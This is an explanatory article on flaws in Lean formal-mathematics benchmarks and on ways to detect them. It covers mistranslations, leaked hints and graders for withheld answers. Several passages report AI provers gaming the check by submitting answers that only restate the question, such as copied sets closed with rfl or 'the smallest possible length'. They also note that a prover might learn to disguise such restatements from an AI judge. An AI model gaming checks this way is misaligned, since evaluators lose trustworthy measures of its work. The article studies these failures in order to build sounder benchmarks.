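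Ammanamanchi and colleagues found an example in FormalMATH, a set of 5,560 problems in Lean. The problem defines *M* as the set of numbers *a*² + 1 and *N* as the set of numbers *b*² − 4*b* + 5, where *a* and *b* are positive integers, and asks for a proof that *M* is part of *N* but not all of it. In ordinary arithmetic, *b*² − 4*b* + 5 equals (*b* − 2)² + 1, so *N* is {1, 2, 5, 10, …} and *M* is {2, 5, 10, …}. The Lean version uses natural numbers, where subtraction stops at zero, so the formula gives 5 when *b* is 1, 2 or 3. This makes *N* {5, 10, …}, which doesn't contain the 2 in *M*. The theorem is therefore false, and *N* is part of *M* instead.

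Sometimes a default doesn't change the answer. Another problem from Liu, Zheng and colleagues is to count the integers that satisfy |*x* − 2| ≤ 5.6. Their Lean version writes 5.6 as 28/5, and since *x* is an integer, Lean uses whole-number division and rounds this down to 5. The count is still 11, because |*x* − 2| is also an integer and can't fall between 5 and 5.6.

### Missing hypotheses and awkward definitions

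People leave out many details when they state a problem, and a theorem can become false if the translator leaves them out too. ProverBench, a test set from the AI company DeepSeek, contains a problem about the integer solutions of *x*² + *y*² − 1 = 4*xy*, in which *u* stands for *y* − 2*x*. The Lean statement omits this definition, so it asserts a formula for every integer *u*, which cannot be true. Adding the definition would not make the theorem true, because the English source already had *x* and *u* swapped in the formula.

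A missing hypothesis does not always make a theorem false, however. A ProofNet exercise from a linear algebra textbook concerns finite-dimensional vector spaces, and the Lean version omits "finite-dimensional". The result still holds in any vector space given the axiom of choice, which is available in Lean, although Ammanamanchi and colleagues regard the condition as essential. The prover therefore has to prove a more general theorem than the student did.

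Definitions can add work even when they are correct. Another ProofNet exercise is about separable metric spaces. The task is to prove that combining a perfect set with a countable one can produce any closed set in such a space. A perfect set is a closed set without isolated points. Lean's library had no definition of perfect sets when ProofNet came out, so ProofNet defined one within the exercise as a closed set that equals its set of cluster points. A later edition, ProofNet#, uses the library's own predicate, `Perfect`. Ammanamanchi and colleagues observe that a mathematician would move freely between the two definitions. But the library's results apply only to `Perfect`, so a prover that starts from the older wording must first prove that the definitions agree.

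Spelling out a definition by hand also risks an error that makes the exercise trivial. Lean's predicate for cluster points, `ClusterPt`, counts every point of a set as a cluster point of that set, even an isolated one. A definition of a perfect set built on it would make every closed set perfect, and the prover could solve the exercise by taking the closed set itself together with the empty set.

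Even a simple definition can add a step to the proof. One miniF2F problem defines an operation that turns positive integers *a* and *b* into *a*<sup>*b*</sup> + *b*<sup>*a*</sup>, and the task is to find its value at 2 and 6. The original Lean statement introduces an unknown function and a hypothesis that defines it on positive numbers. A prover must check that 2 and 6 are positive and then apply the hypothesis to them, which is slightly more bookkeeping than a pupil would do. In Harmonic's edition, the whole theorem is 2⁶ + 6² = 100, so the substitution that the pupil was supposed to perform is already done.

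### Building the background theory

Contest problems use notions that Lean's library already contains. In more advanced mathematics, the prover may have to supply missing theory before it can prove the theorem. *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) measured how well AI models do this. It has 341 tasks from 24 advanced sources, mostly university lecture notes, on material chosen because Lean's library does not cover it directly. Experts wrote the formal statements and the definitions needed to state them. The model received these along with the textbook's proof and had a budget of up to 200 dollars per task.

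OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 281 tasks, and the runner-up, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, completed 211. Astra introduced new definitions in 73.3% of its solutions. Supporting definitions and lemmas made up 94% of the code that its proofs relied on, and the proofs of the required theorems made up the other 6%. The typical solution had about 300 lines. These proportions partly reflect how Arnal and colleagues chose the tasks, so they are weak evidence about contest problems.

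The same experiments suggest that an informal proof may help a strong model very little. Claude Opus 5 solved 204 tasks with the textbook and 200 without it. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 136 with it and 133 without. Arnal and colleagues attribute this to the models' own knowledge of mathematics. The ability to run Lean mattered far more. On a panel of 72 tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 43 or 44 with all its tools but only 4 when it could not test its code. A translation that gave away the idea of a proof would therefore have helped these models very little, because most of the work was writing the argument in Lean.

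Some problems cannot be stated in Lean until someone extends its library. *MathAdv* (Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues, 2026) collects 321 undergraduate and graduate problems, 23 of which have no Lean version for this reason.

### Equivalent wordings

If two formal statements are mathematically equivalent, a perfect prover would solve both or neither. Yuan and colleagues tested 14 systems on 30 of their problems and on versions that experts had reworded without changing the underlying mathematics. They then counted the problems each system solved in only one version. Eleven systems solved more problems only in the original version than only in the reworded one, and the other three showed no difference. Goedel-Prover-V2, an open prover, had the widest gap, solving six problems only in the original version and none only in the reworded one.

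The numbers are small. If wording made no difference to Goedel-Prover-V2, a six-to-nothing split in either direction would still occur about once in 32 trials, and this was the most lopsided of 14 results. Several of the systems are versions of one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. None of the strongest models of late 2026 were tested.

The rewording may also have changed the amount of work required. In one example, the original asks for a proof that all weighted averages of three given points form a certain triangle. The new version asks for a proof that the triangle is the smallest convex set containing the points, so the prover also needs to know or show that this set consists of exactly those averages. A system that fails on the new version may be relying on familiar phrasing, as Yuan and colleagues conclude, or it may be unable to supply this extra step. A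 translator's choice between correct statements can therefore affect the score. Liu, Yin and colleagues gave all their annotators a single set of conventions for this reason.

### Easier in one respect, harder in another

The same statement can contain some faults that make a problem easier and others that make it harder. A FormalMATH problem concerns numbers *a*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>2</sub>, *a*<sub>3</sub> and so on. For every positive *n*, the terms whose positions divide *n* add up to 2<sup>*n*</sup>, and the task is to prove that *n* always divides *a*<sub>*n*</sub>. The Lean version lets *n* be any natural number, including 0. Lean's library gives 0 an empty set of divisors, so when *n* = 0 the sum is 0 but 2<sup>*n*</sup> is 1, and the hypothesis becomes 0 = 1. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the theorem can be proved without solving the original problem.

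But the translation also adds to the goal the claim that 0 divides *a*<sub>0</sub>, which is true only if *a*<sub>0</sub> is 0. The original problem has no *a*<sub>0</sub>. If a translator fixed only the hypothesis, the theorem would go from trivial to false.

An early CombiBench statement had a similar pair of faults. In the original problem, the midpoint of every pair of 997 points in the plane is coloured red, and the solver must prove that there are at least 1,991 red points. The Lean version did not require the points to be distinct. If they all coincide, there is only one red point, so the theorem was false. The Lean version also paired each point with itself, which coloured the original points red. For 997 equally spaced points on a line, the true count is exactly 1,991, and the self-pairs raise it to 1,993. Requiring distinct points without removing the self-pairs would have left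 a theorem slightly weaker than the contest problem. A later version corrects both faults.

### Would a contestant have had to establish it?

Not every choice made in translating a problem distorts it. Liu, Yin and colleagues asked their annotators to make each statement reflect exactly what a human contestant has to do. This suggests that a formal statement leaks something when it supplies what a contestant would have had to establish. It also adds work when it makes the prover establish something a contestant could take for granted.

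| Translator's choice | Would a contestant have to establish it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out the second direction of `imo_1962_p2` | Yes | Leak |
| Supply the droplet's equations | Yes | Leak |
| Assume that the 997 points are distinct | No, the problem takes it for granted | Legitimate |
| Spell out "perfect set" by hand | No, the two definitions are interchangeable on paper | Extra work |
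| Leave standard theory for the prover to build | No, a student could cite it | Extra work |

The test also allows a translation to depart from its source deliberately. One of the source books for AutoformBench prints a formula that is wrong because it omits two factors of ½, so the formal statement includes them.

Some cases are debatable. The hypothesis −1 ≤ *x* in `imo_1962_p2` only ensures that a square root is defined, which contestants may assume, but it is also one end of the interval they have to report. They can read this bound off the question, so the hypothesis gives away very little. It still fails the test, which detects leaks but doesn't measure their size.

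It also applies to material outside the statement. Yuan and colleagues found that some successful proofs were short because Lean's library already held a result close to the one required. For example, the library contains the theorem that the exercise on perfect sets asks for, the Cantor–Bendixson theorem, stated in terms of `Perfect`. A prover can therefore answer the exercise by citing the theorem, which a student could not do.

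## How can a benchmark withhold the answer without accepting a restated question?

When a benchmark withholds the answer, the prover fills two gaps in the Lean file, one for the answer and one for the proof. The kernel checks only that the proof works for that answer, so it also accepts an "answer" that repeats the question. The benchmark therefore needs another check that the prover has answered the question.

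### Two gaps in one file

The design comes from PutnamBench. For the 2008 Putnam problem about functions that preserve denominators, Tsoukalas and colleagues define the answer outside the theorem, and the withheld version amounts to one line:

```
abbrev solution : Set (ℝ → ℝ) := sorry
```

The part between the colon and `:=` is the type, which specifies what kind of object `solution` must be, in this case a set of functions from the real numbers to the real numbers. The theorem states that a function meets the problem's conditions if and only if it belongs to `solution`. An evaluator can test proving alone by replacing `sorry` with the two families of straight lines and leaving the theorem unchanged, so one translation serves for both forms.

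CombiBench uses the same format for its answer problems and calls the two settings "with solution" and "without solution". One problem asks how many permutations of the numbers 1 to 8 leave no even number in its natural position. The answer is left as a gap of type ℕ, and the theorem states that the number of such permutations equals whatever fills the gap. The correct answer is 24,024. Liu, Lin and colleagues added an automatic procedure for marking answers, which PutnamBench lacked.

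A careless comment can still reveal the answer in this format. In an example that Liu, Yin and colleagues print from their reworked miniF2F, a comment after the placeholder gives the correct interval. Lean ignores comments, but a language model reads them, so an evaluator has to remove them before giving the problem to the model.

A benchmark can list the possible answers in the goal instead of leaving a gap, but only if the original question is multiple-choice. For the AMC problem about *a*/*b* + *b*/*a* − *ab*, the goal would be that the expression equals −2, or −1/2, or 1/3, or 1/2, or 2. Contestants see the same five numbers, so the list gives nothing away. The kernel can do all the marking because the prover has no answer to write.

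### A copied question that passes

Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that selects problems for the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024, has published his own rules for stating Olympiad problems in Lean. Myers, in *IMO Lean formalization conventions*, illustrates the two gaps with Fermat's Last Theorem, posed as if it were a contest question. For which exponents *n* does *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> = *c*<sup>*n*</sup> have a solution in positive whole numbers? In slightly different notation from his, the file reads as follows, where *abc* ≠ 0 ensures that none of the three numbers is zero:

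```
def exponents : Set ℕ := sorry

theorem fermat_question :
  exponents =
    {n : ℕ | ∃ a b c : ℕ, a * b * c ≠ 0 ∧ c^n = a^n + b^n} :=
sorry
```

The answer is {1, 2}. The exponent 1 works because 1 + 1 = 2, and the exponent 2 works because 3² + 4² = 5². Ruling out every larger exponent took mathematicians more than 350 years. But a prover can also fill the first gap by copying the set from the theorem:

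```
def exponents : Set ℕ :=
  {n : ℕ | ∃ a b c : ℕ, a * b * c ≠ 0 ∧ c^n = a^n + b^n}
```

The theorem now states that a set equals itself. The tactic `rfl`, short for reflexivity, proves this in one word, and the kernel accepts the proof. The prover's answer is in effect "the exponents that have solutions", which only restates the question.

The trick works on ordinary exercises too. When Liu, Lin and colleagues announced CombiBench on the Lean community's chat server, Niels Voss picked a problem at random. It asks for the value of

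$$\sum_{k=0}^{n} (-1)^k \binom{n}{k} 10^k$$

The sum equals (1 − 10)<sup>*n*</sup>, or (−9)<sup>*n*</sup>, by the binomial theorem. Voss pointed out that a prover could define its answer as the sum itself and finish the proof with `rfl`.

In *The set of all even numbers*, AaronHu (2024) asked on the same server how AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover, had arrived at its answer to an Olympiad problem. Mario Carneiro then asked what would stop an AI from giving the problem's own condition as the answer, and Eric Wieser replied, "What prevents a human contestant doing the same?" A contestant who did so would get no marks, because graders can tell a restated condition from an answer, which the kernel cannot do.

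### Why logic cannot separate them

No condition can be added to the theorem that {1, 2} satisfies and the copied set does not. If {1, 2} is correct, the two sets are equal, so any statement in Lean that is true of one is true of the other. A prover must prove this equality to succeed, so a test that rejected everything provably equal to the set in the question would reject every correct answer.

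An answer and a restated question differ in how the prover has written the set, so a test has to examine the form of the expression. Liu, Zheng and colleagues compare three degrees of sameness. Two expressions are syntactically equal if they have the same structure, definitionally equal if Lean can turn one into the other by unfolding definitions and calculating, and propositionally equal if any proof shows that they are equal. Propositional equality is too generous a test, since a copied question passes it. The stricter two reject legitimate answers. For real numbers, even 2 + 1 and 1 + 2 are not definitionally equal in Lean.

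Some questions also contain requirements that have no formal counterpart. A 1990 Putnam problem, which Sun and colleagues use as an example, defines a sequence that starts with 2, 3 and 6, with each later term computed from the previous three. It asks for a formula that writes the sequence as the sum of two "well-known" sequences. The answer is *n*! + 2<sup>*n*</sup>. Lean has no predicate for being well known, so a prover could instead give the original sequence as the first of the two and a sequence of zeros as the second.

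### Human and AI judges

Myers requires a human reviewer to accept the answer as genuine, and he defines no general form that a program could check. Voss thought the review would be quick, because a reader can see whether a function is simple enough to count as a solution. The reviewer also sees only answers whose proofs Lean has already accepted, a manageable number for a benchmark of a few hundred problems.

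Human review is less practical when a developer uses the same problems for training, since a prover may then produce millions of attempts that need marking at once. Human review also requires judgement in borderline cases. Myers observed in the discussion with Carneiro that three of the 2024 Olympiad problems have an obvious fully simplified answer, which a marker could insist on. The problem AaronHu asked about has no such answer, because "the even integers" can reasonably be written in several ways.

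Jason Rute suggested in the same discussion that a language model could judge the answers. Its instructions would include examples of good answers and of answers that are literally correct but not specific enough, and the model would give a reason before its verdict. This would be fast enough for automatic use.

Nobody in the discussion tested the idea, and results from a related task are discouraging. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* compares language models with human experts as judges of whether a formal statement matches its English source. One leading translation model had a reported accuracy of 97%, but human experts found it was 66%. Spotting a copied condition should be easier than checking a whole translation, so an AI judge might do better there. However, a prover trained against such a judge could still learn to disguise its restatements.

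### Restricting the type of the answer

The type of the gap already limits what a prover can put there. If the type is ℕ, the prover cannot answer with a set, but it can still describe the number instead of finding it. For the AIME triangle problem, whose answer is 245, Sun and colleagues show a proof that Lean accepts with the answer `sInf Property`. Here `Property` is the set of possible lengths of *AB* and `sInf` gives its smallest member, so the answer only restates the question as "the smallest possible length".

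Even a type with only two values does not stop a prover from restating the question. A prover asked a yes-or-no question can answer "yes if the statement is true, and no otherwise", which Lean allows as a definition. A marker can solve the problem for these questions by requiring the literal word `true` or `false`, but that rule restricts the text of the answer rather than its type.

Requiring an answer that Lean can compute wouldn't help either. Myers lets solvers mark their answers as noncomputable, because whether Lean can compute something is irrelevant to whether it is a proper answer. Lean treats √2 and π as noncomputable, though both are good answers, but it can evaluate Voss's copied sum for any given *n*.

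### Comparing with a known answer

If the benchmark's makers know the correct answer, they can check whether the prover's answer is recognisably the same. CombiBench's marking procedure, Fine-Eval, first checks that the prover's completed file compiles without placeholders or new axioms and matches the original everywhere except in the gaps. It then compares the prover's answer with the reference. If they are identical, the answer passes. If not, Fine-Eval tries to prove them equal with `rfl` and with `norm_num`, a tactic that simplifies numerical expressions.

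When both tactics fail, the prover may write its own proof of the equality. A prover could therefore submit a copied question, get the reference answer from this second stage, and only then do the real proof, which would turn an answer-withheld problem back into an answer-given one. To prevent this, Liu, Lin and colleagues cap the second proof at 42 characters, not counting spaces and line breaks. That is enough to show that 10/20 equals 1/2, but not that the copied Fermat set equals {1, 2}, unless Lean's library already contains the theorem.

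The models they tested in 2025 never produced an answer that tested the cap. Their answers were either completely right or completely wrong, and a simpler version of the procedure that used only `rfl` gave identical results.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues developed a similar test, restricted propositional equivalence. Suppose a problem has variables *v*<sub>1</sub>, …, *v*<sub>*n*</sub> and hypotheses φ<sub>1</sub>, …, φ<sub>*p*</sub>. Write *ā* for the reference answer and *â* for the prover's. The two are equivalent in this sense if and only if a fixed set of automatic tactics can prove

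$$\forall v_1, \dots, v_n,\ (\varphi_1 \wedge \dots \wedge \varphi_p) \rightarrow \hat{a} = \bar{a}$$

Besides `rfl` and `norm_num`, the set of five tactics contains `ring_nf`, which rearranges algebraic expressions, `rw_search`, which repeatedly rewrites one side using library theorems, and `aesop`, a general search procedure. These tactics are meant to recognise two ways of writing the same answer without being able to solve the problem.

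Liu, Zheng and colleagues validated the test on 300 answers that language models had written in ordinary language and people had marked right or wrong. The test accepted 97.18% of the answers marked right and none of those marked wrong. This is good evidence that the test can handle differences in notation. It is weaker evidence of how the test handles restated questions, because models are unlikely to restate the question when writing for a human reader.

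The test accepts a restated question when the problem is easy enough for the tactics to solve. If the question is to calculate 48 × 44 and the prover answers "48 × 44", `norm_num` will prove that this equals 2,112 and the answer will pass. These cases matter little because finding the number is trivial, but the tactics can solve more problems as Lean's library grows.

A test against a single reference answer can also reject correct answers when a problem has several. One of the framework's examples asks for a number of the form 2<sup>2<sup>*n*</sup></sup> + 1 that is not prime. The reference is *n* = 5, but *n* = 6 is also correct, and an equality test would reject it because no tactic can prove the two values equal. Sun and colleagues limit their equality test to problems where the complete answer is unique.

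Comparing a prover's answer with the reference answer also goes wrong if the formal statement is faulty. Rute found that an early CombiBench problem had been formalized as finding the size of the smallest set of squares that contains a right triangle, which is 3. The contest problem was to find how many squares must be chosen to guarantee a right triangle. A prover that proved the answer was 3 would have solved the formal problem but failed the comparison, and the reference answer was impossible to prove.

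### The formal problem-solving framework

Liu, Zheng and colleagues designed their test for a framework in which the prover finds the answer during the proof. The framework starts from the claim that an answer exists and splits it into two linked goals. One is to fill a hole with an answer, and the other is to prove that this answer meets the conditions. If the task is to find a solution to *x*² − 1 = 0, putting 1 in the hole turns the second goal into 1² − 1 = 0. When the proof is complete, the framework reads the answer from Lean's record of what filled the hole.

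A prover can cheat by building its answer out of the question. It can also prove separately that an answer exists, then use the axiom of choice to give "the object whose existence I have just proved" as its answer. Banning the axiom is unrealistic because much of Lean's library relies on it.

A stricter version, for problems that ask for all solutions, makes the prover reason forwards from the assumption that *x* meets the condition until it derives a statement to offer as the answer, such as "*x* is 1 or −1". Showing that these values meet the condition is a separate, optional step. A prover could still cheat by offering the condition itself as the answer, since it follows trivially from the assumption.

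The researchers tried the framework on 387 problems from MATH500, 375 from miniF2F and 324 from PutnamBench. The best provers solved 92, 103 and 1, respectively. With the stricter version, the general-purpose model DeepSeek-V3 solved at most 60, 82 and 0.

On the Putnam problems, a prover called LeanSTaR produced 133 answers with proofs that Lean accepted, but the equivalence test rejected every one. Without the test, its score would have been 41% instead of zero. Liu, Zheng and colleagues suspect that training on ordinary theorem proving had taught the provers to supply any object of the right type. In the stricter version, rejected answers never exceeded about 1% of a problem set. The two versions used different models, so some of the improvement may be due to DeepSeek-V3 and not to forward reasoning.

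### Limiting the vocabulary

Sun and colleagues check an answer's vocabulary, without comparing the answer to a reference. Each problem comes with an admissible vocabulary, a list of the Lean constants (named functions, relations and other objects) that may appear in the answer. A program collects every constant in the answer's full expression, ignores those that Lean inserts for bookkeeping, and rejects the answer if any other constant is not on the list.

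For the AIME, the list allows only whole numbers written as numerals, so 245 passes and `sInf Property` fails. For two other school-level contests, the list adds elementary arithmetic, and for the Putnam it adds functions such as factorials, logarithms and sines. If the type shows that the answer is a pair, a set or a function, the program also adds the constants needed to write one.

The lists come from rules of thumb. They covered the known answers to all 75 school-level problems in the experiment but only 301 of the 346 Putnam problems, and the researchers fixed the lists for the other 45 by hand. A new problem has no known answer to test the list against, so a similar error could make the check reject a correct answer.

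A wider list makes copying easier. The vocabulary for the 1990 Putnam problem includes "and", "equals", "less than", addition and powers. The answer to the 2008 problem about functions also needs set-builder notation and "there exists". A list with all of these would permit the copied Fermat set. A list that allowed only sets written out element by element would exclude it, but the prover could then infer that the answer is finite. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their lists rely partly on implicit information about the form of the answer.

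Their own system, Enumerate-Conjecture-Prove, settles the answer before it attempts a proof:

1. A general-purpose language model, GPT-5.4, writes and runs short Python programs that explore small cases.
2. The model proposes an answer in Lean. If the answer does not compile or uses a forbidden constant, it tries again.
3. Goedel-Prover-V2 receives the theorem with the answer already inserted and tries to prove it. It also tries to prove the opposite, and if it succeeds, the model looks for another answer.

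The prover never sees an empty answer gap, so it cannot fill one by restating the question. Liu, Yin and colleagues saw models copy the problem's conditions when given both gaps, and they separate answering from proving in the same way.

With 32 proof attempts per problem, the system solved 18 of the 75 school-level problems, all from 2026 contests held after its models' training data ended. Six of the solved problems came from the first AIME paper, five from the second and seven from the Harvard–MIT tournament. The system also solved 17 of the 346 Putnam problems. It found the correct answer to 68 of the school-level problems and 303 of the Putnam problems, so it mostly failed at proving answers rather than finding them.

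The table shows the results on Putnam problems from both sets of experiments. The first four systems worked in the formal problem-solving framework, and Sun and colleagues tested the other three.

| System | Problems | Solved | Accepted by Lean but rejected by the answer check |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2.5-StepProver | 324 | 0 | 91 |
| LeanSTaR | 324 | 0 | 133 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | 324 | 1 | 72 |
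| TheoremLlama | 324 | 0 | 54 |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 346 | 8 | 134 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 alone | 346 | 7 | 99 |
| Enumerate-Conjecture-Prove | 346 | 17 | 0 |

Some of the rejected answers may have been correct but in an unexpected form, but many were plainly circular. For example, a 2023 Putnam problem asks for the smallest number of ones in the binary form of a positive multiple of 2023. The answer is 3, but GPT-5.4 gave the definition of the minimum instead. If passing Lean's check had been enough, GPT-5.4 alone would have scored 142 and appeared far better than the system that actually solved the most problems.

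### One public statement for everyone

Myers's IMOLean conventions cover the rest of the formal statement as well as the gap for the answer. They forbid the translator to supply anything that a contestant would have to determine, including hints subtler than the answer. One 2024 Olympiad problem has 2,022 monsters hidden on a board with 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns. In a formal solution, Myers found it convenient to prove the result for *N* monsters, but his rules keep the original numbers in the statement. When Myers (2025) invited comments on the rules in *Suggested formalization conventions*, Marcelo Fornet remarked that a more general statement could be a big hint towards the solution.

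The statement must also contain the whole task, including both directions of an "if and only if" and all parts of a multi-part problem, joined in a single theorem. Myers includes even the parts that a contestant could leave unwritten because they are obvious. This may give the prover a little extra work, but the translator doesn't have to decide what is obvious.

Finally, every entrant in a competition between AI systems should receive the same public Lean version of the problems, written by someone independent, just as human contestants who read English all get the same English paper. If each developer wrote its own statements, the wording could favour one prover over another, and nobody could tell how much of a difference in scores came from the translation. Publishing the conventions well in advance also lets all entrants prepare training examples in the same style. Myers does not object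 to developers testing their own versions too, since comparing the results would show how much the wording matters.

Wieser proposed defining the question as a predicate that takes an answer as its input, so that people could prove two translations equivalent without knowing the answer. Myers replied that this moves the hypotheses away from their usual place in a Lean theorem, and that the two translations can be compared directly only if they expect the same type of answer.

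A drawback of using a shared version of Lean's library is that entrants have to agree on one, and their interests conflict. A model trained on an older version has learned names and tactics that may since have changed, so its developer will want to freeze the version early. Organisers who want entrants to share improvements to the library need a recent version.

Coverage is incomplete too. By April 2025, Myers had written statements for five of the six problems from each Olympiad between 2020 and 2024, and many geometry problems still needed definitions that the library lacked. He has been adding these himself, including a 600-line batch for the centres of circles that touch the sides of a triangle.

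Any mistake in a shared problem statement affects everyone who uses it. The surest way to find such mistakes is to write a full formal solution, but Myers says this can easily take 1,000 lines of Lean for an Olympiad combinatorics problem, and his first took 3,000. A person must still approve each answer and check that nothing else in the submitted file changes the meaning of the problem or the answer.

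Myers also accepts that uniform statements are wrong for some purposes. Mathematicians who use an AI research assistant will not follow his conventions, so a system meant for them should train on statements in many styles.

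## How are leaks and mistranslations found?

Few benchmark makers have the resources to write a full solution to every problem, so they rely on easier checks. The easiest is whether Lean accepts the file, but this detects very little. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SHADOWBENCH*, had AI agents translate 178 advanced theorems and their proofs into Lean. The best agent's code compiled for 61.8% of the theorems, but it both compiled and had the intended meaning for only 11.2%. Lean can also accept a typo, because by default it may treat an undeclared name as a new variable. Ammanamanchi and colleagues advise benchmark makers to turn this feature off.

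### Warnings about undefined expressions

A static checker examines a formal statement without trying to solve the problem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote a set of these as Lean programs, mostly to catch the default values that Lean gives to undefined expressions. The checker for division works as follows:

1. It searches the statement for an expression of the form *a*/*b*.
2. It sets up a small theorem, the guard, which says that *b* is not zero.
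3. It tries to prove the guard from the statement's hypotheses with three simple tactics. One looks for the guard among the hypotheses, one simplifies, and one does linear arithmetic on whole numbers.
4. If all three fail, it reports the division.

A hypothesis that *b* is positive is therefore enough to prevent a warning, even without a separate hypothesis that *b* is not zero. For subtraction of natural numbers, the guard is that the second number is no larger than the first. In the FormalMATH problem about the sets *M* and *N*, the guard for *b*² − 4*b* + 5 is 4*b* ≤ *b*². This is false when *b* is 1, so no tactic can prove it and the checker would report the subtraction.

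The tactics prove only about 60% of the guards that hold, which leaves many false alarms. Ammanamanchi and colleagues labelled 55 warnings from ProverBench by hand and found that 13 were false. They also used language models to sort the real warnings from the false ones. The best, Gemini 3.0 Flash, classified 83% correctly, not much better than the 76% achieved by treating every warning as real. GPT-5.2 labelled seven real warnings as false. A real warning may be harmless, as with the inequality |*x* − 2| ≤ 5.6, where Lean's rounding left the answer unchanged.

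### Counterexamples and contradictions

Two other checkers try to prove that a statement is broken. The first looks for a counterexample by trying small values, such as the whole numbers from −10 to 10. For example, the ProverBench statement that never defines *u* fails at *x* = 0, *y* = 1, *u* = 0 and *n* = 0. These values satisfy the equation *x*² + *y*² − 1 = 4*xy*, but they turn the goal's formula into 0 = 1.

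The second tries to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses. For example, a problem in an early version of CombiBench concerns an infinite word that repeats every *N* letters, where *N* is the smallest such number. The translator expressed "smallest" by assuming that the word does not repeat after any number of letters below *N*. But 0 is below *N*, and shifting a word by 0 letters leaves it unchanged. The hypotheses therefore contradict each other, and a prover could prove the theorem without reasoning about words. A later version of CombiBench corrects the fault.

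When either search succeeds, it produces a Lean proof that anyone can recheck. If a search fails, the statement may still be false for larger values, or its hypotheses may contradict each other in a way that simple tactics cannot detect.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran their checkers on 13 released versions of five benchmarks: miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMATH, CombiBench and ProverBench. They reported 4,833 findings, of which 398 were certified (one passage of their paper gives 399). Half of the certified findings, 199, were axioms in ProverBench. An axiom is a statement that a file assumes without proof, so a prover can cite it freely. Another 79 were counterexamples.

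These counts are not error rates, because one statement can trigger several warnings. ProverBench, for example, has 370 findings for 325 problems. The 13 versions also overlap. Seven are editions of miniF2F, and two of those contain the same statements in a different order, so every finding in them is counted twice. The counts also miss some errors, because the checkers never read the English problem and so can't detect a mistranslation that happens to be a sensible theorem.

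### AI review

A language model can compare the formal statement with the English. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested this on 92 problems with labelled errors, collected from community reports and corrections to the benchmarks. For each problem, they asked the model about six types of error separately, giving it a definition and three worked examples each time.

GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors (a recall of 0.91), but about three in four of its alarms were false (a precision of 0.24). Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a recall of 0.87 and a precision of 0.30. The table gives each model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number and equals 1 for a perfect reviewer.

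| Type of error | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong mathematical concept | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Missing, extra or incorrect condition | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Wrong quantifier or index | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Wrong number system | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Faulty source problem | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| Mistranslated goal or premise | 0.18 | 0.15 |

The models did best when a condition or definition was visibly missing or wrong, respectively, and worst when they had to judge whether the translation's logic preserved the meaning. They also scored low on wrong number systems, which the static checkers often catch, so the two methods complement each other.

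Newer reviewers are better but still unreliable on advanced material. The AI judge in *ProofPatch* (2026) was 84.5% accurate overall, but it flagged 78 of 143 graduate-level statements as unfaithful and was right about only 40. Formal evidence, such as a proof that a statement is false, flagged just eight of these statements, seven of them correctly. Benchmark makers who use the AI judge therefore have to check many false alarms by hand, but they will miss most of the errors if they wait for formal evidence.

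### Translating back into English

Language models can also check a formal statement by back-translation. One model translates the Lean statement into English without access to the original problem, and a second decides whether the translation means the same as the original. The Herald paper used this method and reported that its translation model translated about 97% of miniF2F correctly.

*miniF2F-Lean Revisited* repeats this evaluation and adds a check by Lean experts. The AI judge passed 97.5% of the test problems and 97.1% of the validation problems, while the experts accepted 62.7% and 69.7%, or about 66% overall. The gap was smaller for a second translation model, from the developers of Kimina-Prover. The judge passed 98.4% of both sets, and the experts accepted 90.6% of the test problems and 88.1% of the validation problems.

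Part of the gap arises because each translator had 128 attempts per problem, but the experts examined only the first attempt that compiled. With one attempt per problem, the judge usually passed fewer translations than the experts did. For example, it passed 49.6% of Herald's translations of the test problems, while the experts accepted 55.3%.

Repeated attempts magnify the judge's mistakes, even if it isn't especially lenient. Suppose that a judge wrongly accepts 3% of bad translations. If a translator makes 128 independent bad attempts at a problem, the chance that the judge accepts at least one is 98%. A developer who keeps every translation the judge accepts will therefore keep many bad ones.

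Back-translation can also hide errors that depend on Lean's conventions. A model that translates *b*² − 4*b* + 5 back into English will probably write the same formula, so a reader of the English won't see that Lean's subtraction stops at zero.

### Comparing with a trusted statement

If an expert has already translated a problem, Lean can help check a new translation against the expert's. The usual test, BEq, requires proving each statement from the other. *StepFun-Formalizer* (2025) defines the test so that these proofs may use only tactics that preserve a statement's meaning.

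Without such a restriction, the test would be useless. If two theorems are both provable, each follows from the other, because the proof can ignore its assumption. *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that 1 + 1 = 2 is equivalent in this sense to Fermat's Last Theorem, now that Lean has accepted proofs of both.

The restrictions in use do not fully solve the problem. Yu, Wu and colleagues ran BEq+, a later version of the test, on 50 pairs of unrelated but provable statements, and it accepted 94–96% of them as equivalent. An AI scorer accepted only 4% of these pairs. But when they slightly changed the meaning of a statement, for instance by requiring a group to be commutative, the scorer accepted the altered version 42% of the time.

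These pairs were designed to make the tests give wrong results. On more typical translations, BEq+ rarely accepts a wrong translation but often rejects a correct one. *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 1,303 pairs of textbook statements. About 96% of the pairs it accepted were equivalent, but it rejected 38% of the equivalent pairs.

False acceptances will become more common as provers improve, because a stronger prover can prove more statements outright. Li and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to prove that each statement implied the other in 104 pairs that were not equivalent. When they asked only for proofs that compile, it succeeded on 43 to 45 pairs, depending on the wording of the instructions.

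The proposed remedy is to check that the finished proof turns one statement into the other by permitted steps, such as rearranging the logic or rewriting with an equation from Lean's library, and that it actually uses the statement it assumes. This check rejected all 104 pairs. With the best instructions, it accepted 330 of 407 equivalent pairs, compared with 245 for BEq+.

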